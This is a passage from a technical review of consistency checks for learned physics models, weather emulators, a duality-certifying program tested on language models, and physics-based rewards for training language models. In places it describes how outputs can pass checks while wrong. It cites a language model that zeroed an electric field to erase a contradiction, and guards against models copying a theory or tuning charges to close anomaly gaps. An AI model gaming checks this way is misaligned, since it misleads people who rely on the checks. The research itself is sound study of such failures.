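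Someone who does not know the conservation law cannot rely on a network to find it. Bukowski and colleagues trained a network to output a number that stays constant along each trajectory but differs between trajectories. When they gave it no information about the true energy, its output had a squared correlation with the energy of 0.71 for projectiles and less than 0.001 for pendulums and springs.

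### Why adding laws may not be enough

*Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity Through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (Lassen, Thomson and colleagues, 2026) shows the limits of checking more laws. Write the true dynamics as x' = F(x), where x now stands for the whole state of the system and F is the rule that gives its rate of change. The set of rules that satisfy every law on the tester's list contains F, and adding another valid law can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. Lassen and colleagues measure the set's size by the distance from F to the farthest rule in it. Adding laws never increases this distance, but it need not become small unless the laws are enough to identify F.

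For the spring, the distance is infinite if energy conservation is the only law. Multiplying F by any constant changes the speed of the motion but still conserves energy, so the set contains rules arbitrarily far from the true one. More generally, even n − 1 independent conserved quantities in a system with n variables fix the path but not the speed along it. The spring is the case n = 2, where energy alone fixes the circle.

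Budgets are stronger tests. A budget requires a quantity's change over an interval to equal what the dynamics added or removed in that time. In the spring example, the weight's position should change by the sum of its velocities over time. In the first unit of time, the output that runs too fast moves the weight by −0.546, but its velocities add up to only −0.497, so the budget fails. Errors can cancel within an interval, so over one complete cycle both numbers are zero and the budget holds.

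The most demanding test, which S approximates, is whether the trajectory obeys x' = F(x) at every moment. A trajectory that passes it passes all the others, but a program can apply it only at the states and times in the output. Tests of particular features are weaker and can give different results from conservation tests. A computed spring that gradually loses energy can still swing with exactly the right period, so it passes a period test but fails an energy test, while the motion that runs too fast does the opposite.

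Lassen and colleagues' argument is mathematical and does not show how large the remaining errors are in practice. A real model learns its rule from data rather than drawing one at random from those that satisfy the laws, and the data may rule out many of them.

### Weather forecasts

Traditional weather models solve the equations of fluid motion on a grid in small time steps. Machine-learned models such as Pangu-Weather and GraphCast learn from past weather to predict the atmosphere several hours ahead, and use each prediction as the input for the next. Most of them train on ERA5, a reanalysis that combines past observations with a physics-based model to reconstruct the state of the atmosphere.

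The equivalent of S is hard to calculate for these forecasts. In *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model*, Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026) had one state every six hours, which was too infrequent to estimate rates of change. Researchers therefore rely mainly on global totals and on balances between forces.

Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, tested ten-day forecasts starting on every day of 2020. The models included HRES, the European weather centre's physics-based forecast, and NeuralGCM, which combines a physics solver with neural networks. They measured the drift in total dry air mass, water and energy as a percentage per day. Dry air mass should stay constant, but the atmosphere gains water through evaporation and loses it as rain or snow, and it also gains and loses energy. The forecast archive did not include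 evaporation and precipitation for all models, so they could not test whether the water budget closed. Instead, they subtracted the trend in ERA5 from the drift in both water and energy.

They also tested two approximate balances. In geostrophic balance, the force from pressure differences cancels the effect of the Earth's rotation, so away from the equator, large-scale winds blow along lines of equal pressure. In hydrostatic balance, the upward push from air pressure supports the weight of the air, so the thickness of a layer of air depends on its temperature. The real atmosphere departs from both, so the table gives each forecast's imbalance minus ERA5's. A negative number means the forecast is more balanced than ERA5.

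| Model, after ten days | Dry air drift (% per day) | Water drift (% per day) | Energy drift (% per day) | Excess geostrophic imbalance (m/s) | Excess hydrostatic imbalance (m²/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | +0.0003 | −0.10 | −0.0101 | +0.17 | −1.67 |
| Pangu-Weather | +0.0023 | −0.27 | −0.0175 | +1.76 | −12.26 |
| GraphCast | −0.0031 | +0.18 | −0.0023 | +2.08 | −19.45 |
| NeuralGCM | −0.0001 | +0.02 | +0.0029 | −0.50 | −11.92 |
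| FuXi | no data | no data | no data | +28.79 | −33.63 |

Some of these results are clear warnings. GraphCast gains nearly 2% too much water over ten days, and the winds and pressures in FuXi, another machine-learned model, become badly mismatched. But the energy test would rank GraphCast well above HRES, which solves the physical equations. Kasteleyn and colleagues point out that the designers of operational forecasts care more about accuracy over days than about closing long-term budgets. NeuralGCM's good score for dry air is also somewhat suspect, because it reflects ERA5 at least as much as NeuralGCM. The mass of dry air is the total mass, calculated from surface pressure, minus the water vapour, and for NeuralGCM the researchers took the surface pressure from ERA5.

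Every model is more balanced than ERA5 in the hydrostatic column, which Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute to blurring. A model trained to minimise squared error is penalised twice for a storm in the wrong place, once for the missing storm and once for the false one, so it learns to predict a smooth average. The finest detail that GraphCast retains grows from about 320 km at 12 hours to 1,130 km at ten days. A smooth atmosphere has fewer sharp features that disturb the balance, so the output satisfies the test partly by leaving out what makes the problem hard, as in a milder version of the weight that never moves.

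A fairer comparison would smooth the reference to match the model's output. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) makes this comparison for three models. GraphCast and Aurora were slightly closer to geostrophic balance than full-resolution ERA5 on most levels, and ArchesWeather was much closer. Smoothing ERA5 to match each model removed most of these differences.

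Not all models make forecasts that are too smooth. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), most models trained on squared error lost wind energy during the forecast, but FCN3, which was trained on a score for probabilistic forecasts, gained it. Pasquini and colleagues found that Bris, a regional model with a 2.5 km grid, produced too much fine detail in its forecasts of Poly, a storm that hit the Netherlands in July 2023. Bris had relatively low average errors, but checking the balances revealed a fault that those scores had missed. It disrupted several balances much more than a physics-based model with the same grid, mostly because of fine-scale noise. Noise that barely changes the pressure at each point can greatly change the differences between neighbouring points, and the balances depend on those differences. Pasquini and colleagues compared Bris with both the physics-based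 forecast and the observation-based analysis of the same storm, because storms have real imbalances and not every imbalance in a forecast is an error.

### Testing how the circulation evolves

Lassen and colleagues tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FengWu on the Northern Annular Mode, an index of the large-scale circulation around the Arctic, at heights where the pressure is 50 to 100 hectopascals. In 46 winters of ERA5 data, they found 772 starting times when the index was close to neutral. They then searched for earlier conditions, such as the strength of waves travelling up through the atmosphere, that predicted where the index went next. Of more than four million pairs of conditions, 672 passed their reliability tests. For each of these pairs, they checked whether the index moved the same way in the models' forecasts as in ERA5.

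FengWu had the lowest errors in temperature and wind at every forecast length. Over days 6 to 10, its average temperature error was 23% lower than GraphCast's and 19% lower than Pangu-Weather's. But Pangu-Weather best reproduced the average path of the index, with an error of 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for FengWu and 0.17 for GraphCast. When the index was about to fall sharply, FengWu had the largest error, 0.33.

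This needs the reference data, so it is not a consistency check. Lassen and colleagues also did not run conservation tests on the same forecasts, so their experiment directly shows only that low forecast error does not guarantee the right dynamics. Kasteleyn and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. In their forecasts, GraphCast's energy drift was about an eighth of Pangu-Weather's and its water drift was also smaller, but Pangu-Weather followed the Arctic circulation better in Lassen and colleagues' experiment. The two studies used different dates and measured different things, but the comparison gives no reason to think that the model with less drift has better dynamics.

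The circulation test also has limitations. ERA5 is a reconstruction rather than the true atmosphere, and the relationships are predictive rather than causal. Some of the earlier conditions cover up to 30 days, which is more history than the models receive, so a forecast could fail because it lacked information even if the model had learned the dynamics correctly.

### Laws built into a model

Designers can build a conservation law into a model's architecture or add a corrector that adjusts each output until the law holds. The residual is then zero even when the output is wrong, so checking the law again can't detect the error.

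Chapman, Schreck and Sha (2026) show how much this can conceal in *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators*. Their model, CAMulator, is a fast imitation of a physics-based climate model, with a corrector that scales rain and snow everywhere by the same factor so that total precipitation equals evaporation minus the increase in water stored in the air. Suppose the network predicts that 100 units of water evaporate and the air gains 2, so 98 must fall. If the network predicts 80 units of precipitation, the corrector multiplies it by 1.225, and if it predicts 49, the corrector multiplies it by 2. The budget closes in both cases. If 90 units really evaporated and the air gained 2, only 88 should fall, but the corrector still produces 98 and the budget still closes.

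During 18 rounds of extra training, every corrected output closed the water budget to machine precision, but the network's own precipitation went from 4.0% too low to 19.8% too low, and the correction it needed grew from 2.4% to 24.1%. The training scored only the corrected output. Halving or doubling the network's precipitation does not change that output, so the training did not penalize drift in the total.

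Chapman and colleagues fixed this by scoring the uncorrected output and penalising its imbalance, which brought the correction below 1% within one round. In four short test runs, the problem appeared only when they scored the corrected output and used no penalty. They did not show that the delivered forecasts had become worse. The corrected global total had become slightly more accurate, but they had lost a warning sign. The size of the correction is the residual that a check would have measured, so they recommend recording it along with the errors before and after correction.

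Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators*, measured the effect of a similar corrector on the climate model ACE2. It improved physical consistency much more than accuracy. The corrector reduced the largest drift in dry air, expressed as surface pressure, from 1,332 pascals (over 1% of normal air pressure) to 0.06 pascals. It also eliminated negative precipitation values, which made up a third of all precipitation values without it. At 24 hours, the corrector reduced errors by 1% for temperature and 2.6% for precipitation. It gave no clear gain for precipitation at 72 hours, and over ten days it increased the precipitation error by 2.5%.

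The network also adapted to having a corrector. When Zhang and colleagues switched the corrector off, networks trained with it had 60% larger precipitation errors at 24 hours than networks trained without it, but 13% smaller errors at ten days. The accuracy of the corrected forecast therefore does not reliably show what the network itself has learned. The experiment used only three training runs per condition, and the reversal contradicted the researchers' preregistered hypothesis.

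One advantage of building in a law is stability. If the energy ½(x² + v²) stays at ½, neither x nor v can exceed 1 in magnitude, so the output cannot grow without limit. McGreivy and Hakim showed in *Invariant preservation in machine learned PDE solvers via error correction*, which predates these models, that preserving the right quantities guarantees stability. They do not promise accuracy, since they consider some error inevitable when a learned solver takes large steps. In closed or periodic systems, their corrections do not make an already accurate solver worse.

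Building conservation into a network helps most in long runs. In *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* (2026), researchers trained networks of similar size to predict motion under gravity and ran them for 2,000 steps, 100 times the length used in training. The error levelled off in a network with a symplectic structure, which keeps energy nearly constant by design. An unstructured network and one with a penalty for changing the energy had both passed the researchers' error limit by about step 300.

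*An Invariant Compiler for Neural ODEs in AI-Accelerated Scientific Simulation* (2026) reports a smaller gap for the predator-prey equations. In runs ten times the training length, the conserved quantity deviated by at most 0.0004 in a network with the law built in and by at most 0.0034 in an ordinary one. A network that was only penalized for violating the law initially did about as well as the one with the law built in, but later fell behind.

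### When the law does not apply

A conservation check gives false alarms when the system is not closed. Suppose friction slows the weight on the spring, so that v' = −x − 0.2v. The energy of the correct solution falls to about 14% of its starting value by t = 10, so a program that expects constant energy would reject that solution. The program could instead require that energy never increase, which is a weaker test, or check that the energy lost equals the work done against friction. S still works if the program uses the new equation. Each option requires someone to notice the friction first.

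Coarse data cause false alarms even when the law applies. Chapman and colleagues ran their water-budget calculation on a year of output from the physics-based model that CAMulator imitates. The average correction was only 0.024%, but the corrections for individual six-hour steps had a standard deviation of 2.22%, because the calculation uses totals six hours apart. If these corrections follow a bell curve, a tolerance of 2.22% would reject about a third of the correct steps. Averaging over many steps works much better because the random errors mostly cancel, so a persistent bias of a few percent stands out.

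Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, developed a procedure for screening laws before using them to test surrogates, which are fast learned replacements for simulations. The tester must give a physical or software reason for expecting the law to hold, confirm that its preconditions are met, and check that the system's boundaries are compatible with it. The tolerance must also exceed the measuring method's error. If a law fails this screening, the tester can reject it, postpone it until there is more evidence, or keep it only as a rough stress test. The tests can return verdicts such as "out of domain" and "inconclusive" as well as pass and fail.

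Li and colleagues' main example is a neural network that predicts the flow of a fluid past a cylinder. If the fluid is incompressible, as much must flow into each small region as flows out. On the coarse mesh, however, even the reference simulation failed this test noticeably, so they postponed the test. They instead compared the network's imbalance with that of the reference and found a difference of less than 1%, which shows only that the network is about as unbalanced as its training data. For air flowing around a wing fast enough to compress, their procedure rejected the law altogether.

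A symmetry test was more informative. If the setup is symmetric, reflecting the input should reflect the predicted flow. The cylinder in the original data was 7.2 mm off centre, so a failure there could have come from the geometry. Li and colleagues therefore built symmetric meshes. The network failed the test in all 18 runs on them, although its median one-step error on ordinary data was only about 2%. The symmetric meshes had no cylinder and were unlike the training data, so these failures are weak evidence about the network's accuracy on normal cases.

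Li and colleagues also introduced ten deliberate faults to see which tests would respond. The flow-balance test responded to errors in boundary conditions and data scaling, and the symmetry test responded to mixed-up physical variables and wrong mesh connections. Another test checked that renumbering the mesh points did not change the prediction. The original network and every faulty version passed it perfectly.

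## Consistency checks on claims in quantum field theory

Quantum field theory describes particles as disturbances in fields that fill space. Physicists working in the more formal parts of the subject usually have neither experimental data to test a claim against nor a fixed set of axioms to prove it from, so they judge it mainly by whether it passes consistency checks.

A duality claim is that two different theories have the same physics at low energies, so low-energy experiments could not tell them apart, even though the theories can contain different particles and forces. Such claims are useful because one theory's interactions may be weak, which makes calculations easy, when the other's are strong. The same difference makes the claims hard to test directly, since calculations in at least one of the theories are usually hard.

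In *Electric-Magnetic Duality in Supersymmetric Non-Abelian Gauge Theories*, Seiberg proposed a well-known family of dualities. The first theory in each pair resembles the theory of quarks and gluons, with some number of colours (the charges that gluons act on) and flavours (types of quark). The second has the same number of flavours and extra particles called mesons, and its number of colours is the number of flavours minus the first theory's number of colours. For example, if the first theory has three colours and five flavours, the second has two colours, five flavours and 25 mesons. Seiberg supported the proposal with consistency checks rather than a proof.

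### Matching anomalies

The sharpest of these checks compares 't Hooft anomalies, which are numbers calculated from the charges of a theory's fermions (the class of particles that includes quarks). Intriligator (2005) explains in *IR Free or Interacting?* that these numbers are the same at high and low energies, much as the energy of the spring in the previous section stays the same over time. Two theories with the same low-energy physics must therefore have the same anomalies.

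Seiberg's theories are supersymmetric, which means that every particle has a partner, and each gluon's partner is a fermion. The fermions carry a charge called R, and the anomaly Tr R³ is the sum of the cubes of these charges. In the theory with three colours, there are eight gluon partners with charge 1 and 30 quarks (3 colours × 5 flavours × 2, for quarks and antiquarks) with charge −0.6. The theory with two colours has three gluon partners with charge 1, 20 quarks with charge −0.4 and 25 meson partners with charge −0.2. The two sums are

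8 × 1³ + 30 × (−0.6)³ = 8 − 6.48 = 1.52

3 × 1³ + 20 × (−0.4)³ + 25 × (−0.2)³ = 3 − 1.28 − 0.20 = 1.52

If someone left out the mesons, the second sum would be 1.72 and the check would fail. The sum of the charges themselves, Tr R, is −10 in both theories.

### A certificate for duality claims

In *DUALITYCERT*, Yu (2026) turned checks of this kind into a program. DualityCert takes two theories as input, each written as a directed graph whose nodes are forces and whose arrows are matter fields. Each theory comes with its R-charges and a superpotential, a polynomial that describes how the fields interact.

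The program runs four families of checks. The anomaly checks require some anomalies to cancel within each theory and others to match between the two theories. The superpotential checks require every term to be compatible with the theory's forces and to have a total R-charge of 2. The third family compares the central charge, which roughly measures a theory's number of independent degrees of freedom. The fourth compares the chiral ring, a set of field combinations that both theories should share, but it covers only combinations up to a limited length and omits quantum corrections.

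These families overlap. The central charge, a = (3/32)(3 Tr R³ − Tr R), is 1.365 for both theories above. It matches whenever Tr R³ and Tr R both match, so comparing it can't catch anything that the anomaly checks miss. The anomaly comparison is also narrower than Seiberg's, because Yu's test claims include only the R-symmetry. That leaves two numbers to compare, while Seiberg matched six.

DualityCert issues a certificate if at least one check passes and none fails. The certificate lists the outcome of every check, including those the program could not judge, and states only that the program found no inconsistency. A failure isn't conclusive either, because a true duality could in principle fail the chiral-ring comparison. Yu describes this comparison as a proxy, because a single meson in one theory can correspond to a pair of quarks in the other, so the lengths of the combinations need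 not match.

### Repairing broken claims

Yu used the program to test whether language models can repair faulty claims. To build the benchmark, Yu took pairs of theories that DualityCert certifies and introduced one fault into the second theory in each pair. Of the 145 broken claims, 52 have altered R-charges, 42 have a changed number of colours at one node, 38 lack a term in the superpotential and 13 have a term with the wrong sign. The model receives both theories and must return a complete corrected version of the second.

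Yu compared five policies:

- a single attempt;
- up to five rounds in which the model learns only that its last attempt failed;
- up to five rounds in which it also learns the names of the failed checks;
- the same, but with meaningless placeholders instead of names;
- up to eleven independent attempts, stopping at the first that earns a certificate.

Yu also combined the first three policies, in order, into a staged policy with the same limit of eleven attempts as the last one. Yu preregistered the experiment, fixing the analysis before the first model call. Yu ran each policy three times on each of the two main models, DeepSeek-Chat and Qwen-Plus, and later added MiniMax-M2.5 under a separate preregistered plan.

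| Difference in success rate (percentage points) | DeepSeek-Chat | Qwen-Plus | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry without details, compared with a single attempt | +8.3 | +7.1 | +11.5 |
| Names of failed checks, compared with retry without details | −1.8* | +8.7 | +2.8* |
| Names of failed checks, compared with placeholders | 0.0* | +6.4 | −0.7* |
| Staged policy, compared with independent attempts | −10.3 | +14.7 | −9.0 |

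\* Not statistically significant.

Retrying roughly doubled the success rate of both main models, from about 8% to 17% for DeepSeek-Chat and from about 7% to 14% for Qwen-Plus. Part of this gain may come from having up to five chances instead of one. Naming the failed checks helped only Qwen-Plus. Yu meant the placeholders to isolate the value of the names, but warned in advance in the protocol that the placeholders might also affect how a model behaves.

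With eleven attempts, the better policy depends on the model, which is more surprising. The two main models did about equally well on a single attempt, so a difference in basic ability doesn't obviously explain the reversal. In the staged policy, unlike the other, later attempts build on earlier ones, some of them receive feedback, and the budget is split into three parts. Yu does not identify which of these differences matters.

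Long exchanges often end in unusable output. On MiniMax-M2.5, this happened in 38% of runs with retry and 45% of runs with named checks, but in 11% of single attempts. Eleven independent attempts repaired 54% of the claims on that model, about twice as many as five rounds with named checks.

Success was much rarer on harder problems. In two exploratory runs, Yu gave DeepSeek-Chat 120 claims with two faults each and compared a single attempt, a retry without details and a retry with named checks. No method repaired more than eight claims (7%) in either run. Yu also tried more detailed feedback in one of the runs, which led to only two repairs.

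### Starting afresh or repairing

Experiments in other fields also disagree about whether feedback beats fresh attempts. Li and Li (2026) offer a partial explanation from theorem proving in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*. They found that a correct error message can help a model repair a failed proof, but seeing its own failed proof makes the model do worse. Most of this harm disappeared when they replaced the failed proof with one for a different theorem. In their tests, neither one-step feedback in any form nor 64 rounds of repair showed an advantage over fresh attempts on the same token budget.

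*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports a similar pattern for small models that write code. Seeing their own failed program lowered the success rate by 6 to 7 percentage points in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and real feedback worked no better than placebo feedback. At 7 billion parameters, fresh attempts and the best repair method performed about equally well.

Stronger models may benefit more from feedback. In *AlgoVeri* (2026), where models write programs along with machine-checkable proofs, the strongest models reliably improved over repeated rounds of feedback, but for open models, chains of repairs did no better than the same number of independent attempts. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that repair matched or beat fresh attempts at coding problems for all but the smallest of four models. That comparison also changed the randomness of the models' outputs,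 so feedback may not explain the whole difference. For anyone with a fixed budget, it is worth testing both approaches on the model they plan to use.

### Guards against empty passes

A theory always matches itself, so a model could pass every comparison by returning a copy of the first theory. DualityCert therefore rejects verbatim copies, but this rule alone would not stop a model from renaming the fields and submitting the same theory.

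The program also withholds the residuals. If the two values of Tr R³ are 1.52 and 1.72, the program reports at most that "global anomaly matching" failed, without giving either value or the gap between them. This makes it less convenient to adjust a charge until the gap closes, but the model could still do so by calculating the sums itself, since it has both theories and the formula is standard.

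The third measure is a stricter final check. For 111 of the 145 claims, the model's feedback during the exchange comes from a chiral-ring comparison of combinations of up to three fields, while the final check covers combinations of up to five. A repair that happens to match only the shorter combinations will fail the final check. For the other 34 claims, which include fields that none of the forces act on, the two checks are the same. The stricter check extends the earlier comparison but does not test a new kind of physics.

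### Certified but wrong

In this experiment, a repair succeeds if DualityCert certifies it. Yu does not report how many certified repairs restored the original theory. Someone could count these from the public records of every attempt, although a repair that differs from the original might still be correct.

The experiment also can't measure how often DualityCert catches faults, because Yu kept a broken claim only if the program rejected it. The program therefore catches every fault in the benchmark by construction. Yu dropped 52 candidates because the program gave an unexpected verdict. Some may have contained errors the program couldn't detect, while others may have been harmless changes, since redefining a field can sometimes undo a flipped sign. The original pairs all had certificates, so the benchmark can't provide a false alarm rate.

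When a model rarely succeeds, even a few missed errors matter. DeepSeek-Chat produced a certified repair about 8.3% of the time on a single attempt. If 2% of its wrong repairs passed, they would make up more than a fifth of its certified repairs, and drawing more attempts would not make a certificate more trustworthy.

Brodie, Cho and Intriligator, in *Misleading Anomaly Matchings?*, give an infinite family of theories in which anomaly matching points to the wrong answer. Each has a force based on the group SO(N), the rotations in N dimensions, and one matter field S. The simplest guess is that at low energies only N − 1 free composite particles remain, which correspond to the traces of S², S³ and so on up to Sᴺ. For N = 5, the original theory has ten gluon partners with charge 1 and 14 matter fermions with charge −3/7. The four composites have fermions with charges 1/7, 5/7, 9/7 and 13/7.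 The sums of the charges are

10 × 1 + 14 × (−3/7) = 4

1/7 + 5/7 + 9/7 + 13/7 = 4

The sums of the cubes also agree, at about 8.90, and both anomalies match for every N. But Brodie and colleagues argue that the guess is wrong. If S has a large mass, the N = 5 theory has three supersymmetric lowest-energy states, while the guess predicts none.

Vartanov (2010), in *On the ISS model of dynamical SUSY breaking*, reached the same conclusion using the superconformal index, which counts certain protected combinations of fields with plus and minus signs. The original theories and the proposed composites have different indices even though their anomalies match. The argument depends on the index staying the same from high to low energies, which nobody had proved at the time. These examples show why DualityCert's anomaly checks are not enough, though they don't show that it would certify a false claim,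 because it does not handle SO(N) forces.

DualityCert lists 23 checks in its registry but leaves 12 of them unjudged. These 12 include matching the index and testing whether two theories still agree after someone adds masses or makes other changes, the two tests that exposed the misleading matches. The program also doesn't check for the Witten anomaly, which makes some theories with two colours inconsistent, and its chiral-ring comparison leaves out baryons (combinations of as many quarks as there are colours). *'t Hooft Anomaly Matching for Discrete Symmetries* adds tests based on the anomalies of discrete symmetries, which ruled out several proposals about low-energy physics, including some claims that a theory is dual to a version of itself.

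DualityCert also omits a-maximization, a method for finding the correct R-charges. It checks whether the charges it receives are consistent, but not whether they are the right ones. As Intriligator explains, the correct choice gives a local maximum of the central charge among the allowed choices. In Seiberg's example, suppose someone raises the R-charge of the three-colour theory's quarks by 0.1, lowers that of its antiquarks by 0.1, and makes the corresponding changes of 0.15 in the two-colour theory. Tr R³ falls to 0.98 in both theories, Tr R stays at −10, and the superpotential still has a total charge of 2. The anomaly, superpotential and central-charge checks all pass, but the central charge has fallen from 1.365 to 1.213, so the new charges would fail a-maximization. A model could not make this mistake in Yu's repair task, where the first theory is fixed, but it could if it proposed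 both theories itself.

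## Training language models with physical laws as the reward

Researchers trained neural networks on physical laws before they tried it with language models, and the training sometimes failed. A physics-informed neural network takes a time and a place and outputs the value of some quantity there, such as temperature. Training penalises the residual of a differential equation at many sample points, along with any mismatch with the given starting and boundary values, so it doesn't need a known solution. *Characterizing Possible Failure Modes in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Krishnapriyan et al., 2021) showed that such networks could solve easy versions of some simple equations but got harder versions badly wrong. The networks were large enough to represent the right solutions, but training did not find them.

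An output can have a small residual and a large error, as in this population model. Let x be the population as a fraction of the most its habitat can support, and suppose it grows according to x' = x(1 − x) from a starting value of 0.01. By t = 10 the true value is 0.996. Suppose a network outputs a population that starts at 0.01, falls steadily to zero by t = 1 and stays there. The starting value is correct, and from t = 1 onwards the residual is exactly zero, because a population that stays at zero satisfies the equation. The mean squared residual from t = 0 to t = 10 is about 0.00002, but the final value is too low by 0.996.

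One reason is that the equation amplifies small errors. Near zero, the gap between two solutions grows by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time, so a slight violation at the start can determine the rest of the solution.

The other reason is that training may get stuck at the wrong answer. A network improves in small steps that each reduce the penalty, but the penalty can have to rise before the network reaches the right solution. If X is the true solution and the network outputs aX, the residual is −a(1 − a)X². This is zero for the extinct population (a = 0) and for the right solution (a = 1). Halfway between them, the mean squared residual is 0.022, about a thousand times larger than for the wrong answer above. Krishnapriyan and colleagues also blamed the difficulty of the optimisation. They greatly reduced the errors by starting with an easier equation and gradually making it harder, or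 by solving for one short stretch of time after another.

### Models that write solvers

A language model can instead write a program that solves the equation, and a verifier can score the program's output. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on partial differential equations, which describe quantities that depend on several variables, such as position and time. They first taught three Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, to imitate 71 standard solvers for eight families of equations. Then, during reinforcement learning, each model wrote eight programs for each problem.

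The reward multiplies three factors:

R = V × exp(−E/0.05) × exp(−L/2)

V is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in the required format, and 0 otherwise. E is the relative error of the output against a hidden reference solution. L is the relative difference between the size of the output's residual, ρ, and that of the reference solution's residual, ρ*, so L = |ρ − ρ*|/ρ*. Even a good reference solution has some residual, because it gives values only at the points of a grid.

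The exponentials give partial credit, unlike a pass-or-fail test. Each one equals the probability of passing a test whose tolerance is random and follows an exponential distribution, with a mean of 0.05 for E and 2 for L.

Only L involves a physical law, and a program cannot calculate it without the reference solution. L also affects the reward much less than the relative error does. A relative error of 5% reduces the reward to 37% of its maximum, whereas the residual must reach three times the reference's to do the same. If a program returns zeros everywhere for an equation that zero satisfies, as with the extinct population, its residual is zero, so L is 1 and the third factor is 0.61. Its relative error is 100%, so the second factor is about two billionths. The reward for this answer is therefore close to zero almost entirely because of the comparison with the reference solution.

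Cai and colleagues counted a program as successful if its error was at most 1%. On the eight families used in training, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on a single attempt rose from zero to 68%, and the largest model reached 89%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose model from 2025, succeeded 24% of the time when it could not debug the solver it wrote.

They also tested ten equations that the models had not trained on. With eight attempts per case, the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 57% of cases, up from 28% after imitation alone, and the median error of its best attempt fell from 14.5% to 0.4%. Success on the heat equation rose from 0 to 100%, but the Korteweg–De Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water, remained difficult. A case counted as solved if any of the eight programs worked, so a user would still need a way to identify a working one.

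To see what the continuous reward added, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model with V alone and with V times the error factor. The error factor raised success on the training equations from 58% to 71% with one attempt and from 76% to 84% with eight. Because this factor compares outputs with known solutions, the gains support making that comparison but are not evidence for rewarding obedience to a physical law. The full reward, which adds the residual factor, reached 68% and 83% on the same equations, so rewarding obedience to the law brought no visible gain there. On the held-out equations, the eight-attempt success rate was 57% with the residual factor and 33% without it. The residual factor may help a model with unfamiliar equations, but these two figures come from separate comparisons, and other differences between the runs could explain the gap.

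### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

Physics word problems add a difficulty because the model has to work out the situation before it can apply any law. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem in which a spring launches a charged ball along a horizontal rail and then round a quarter-circle into an electric field. A model wrote that one end of the horizontal rail was higher than the other, and so got a negative value for the square of the ball's speed, which is impossible. It then set the electric field to zero, which removed the contradiction. A reward for consistency alone could encourage this kind of repair.

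Their method makes the model write its answer in two parts. It first describes the situation, listing the objects, the constraints, the governing equations and a plan. It then writes the solution as pseudocode, an informal version of a computer program. The reward is

R = 0.4 R_M + 0.4 R_S + 0.2 R_A

R_M scores the description against a reference description that the researchers derived from the problem and its known solution. GPT-4o-mini extracts three things from each description: which law applies to which quantity, how the equations share variables, and what each equation assumes. A program then measures the overlap.

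R_S is the share of physics tests that the solution passes. A small language model translates the pseudocode into Python, which a program then runs. Some tests check laws such as conservation of energy or the balance of forces. Others check that the intermediate values agree with the final answer, or that the outputs respond correctly when the inputs are changed. R_A is the reward for a correct final answer. A solution with a wrong final answer can still earn up to 0.8.

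The researchers generated the tests for each problem from a library of 147 physical laws before training and did not change them afterwards. They based the tests on the problem rather than on the model's description of it, so a model cannot pass simply by describing the problem in a way that suits its answer.

Two solutions to the ball problem show the need for this. Both list the same forces, but one wrongly treats the ball's kinetic energy as constant round the curve because the vertical forces cancel. It gives the speed at the end as √(gR), where R is the radius of the curve and g the acceleration due to gravity, when the right answer is √(3gR). It then gives the ball's later path as y² = 2Rx, which follows from the wrong speed, so its results agree with each other. A test based on the actual forces catches the error, because the electric field also pushes the ball sideways, and the total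 work on it is mgR rather than zero.

The table gives the percentage of sub-questions that two Qwen3-VL models answered correctly in two sets of physics problems, PhysReason and PHYSICS. The "judge" row shows the best result from rewards based on a language model's assessment of the solution.

| Reward used in training | PhysReason, 8B model | PhysReason, 4B model | PHYSICS, 8B model | PHYSICS, 4B model |
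|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0 | 28.6 | 18.5 | 13.1 |
| Final answer only | 32.8 | 30.4 | 19.2 | 17.7 |
| Language-model judge | 37.1 | 32.6 | 23.8 | 17.9 |
| Description and final answer | 44.0 | 43.0 | 25.1 | 18.9 |
| Physics tests and final answer | 45.3 | 42.5 | 25.7 | 19.0 |
| All three | 47.9 | 44.8 | 29.0 | 22.2 |

Adding the physics tests to the final-answer reward raised the larger model's PhysReason score by 12.5 points over the final-answer reward alone. The tests outperformed the description score most clearly on the hardest problems, where the larger model scored 24.2% with the tests and 17.6% with the description score, perhaps because long derivations have more steps that could break a law. The smaller model showed little difference on these problems (20.6% and 19.8%).

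Part of the gain may come from the two-part format, because the models in the last three rows first learned from solutions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten in that format. But the rewriting can't explain all of the gain, because a judge-based reward did no better with the rewritten solutions (32.9%) than with the original ones (33.2%). When Yang and colleagues skipped this first stage of training, the full reward still beat the same judge-based reward by 37.3% to 31.4%. The first stage clearly matters too, since the full reward reached 47.9% with it.

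The physics tests seem to help partly by giving the model something to learn from when all its answers are wrong. The training algorithm compares eight solutions to the same problem, and the model learns nothing if they all score the same. All eight scored the same in 29.9% of groups with a final-answer reward and in 9.3% with the tests. In groups where every final answer was wrong, 64.1% of the solutions still earned some credit.

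Yang and colleagues also measured the checker's mistakes. They found that 4.9% of correct solutions failed every test. This understates the false alarm rate, because it leaves out correct solutions that failed only some tests and those whose translated code did not run. The false pass rate was 15.8%, mostly because of errors that no test covered, such as a mistake in simplifying the final expression. The final-answer reward is meant to catch these errors, but it makes up only a fifth of the total reward. Both rates cover the outputs of a whole training run, so they do not show whether false passes became more common during training.

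### When the reward tests two digits of twelve

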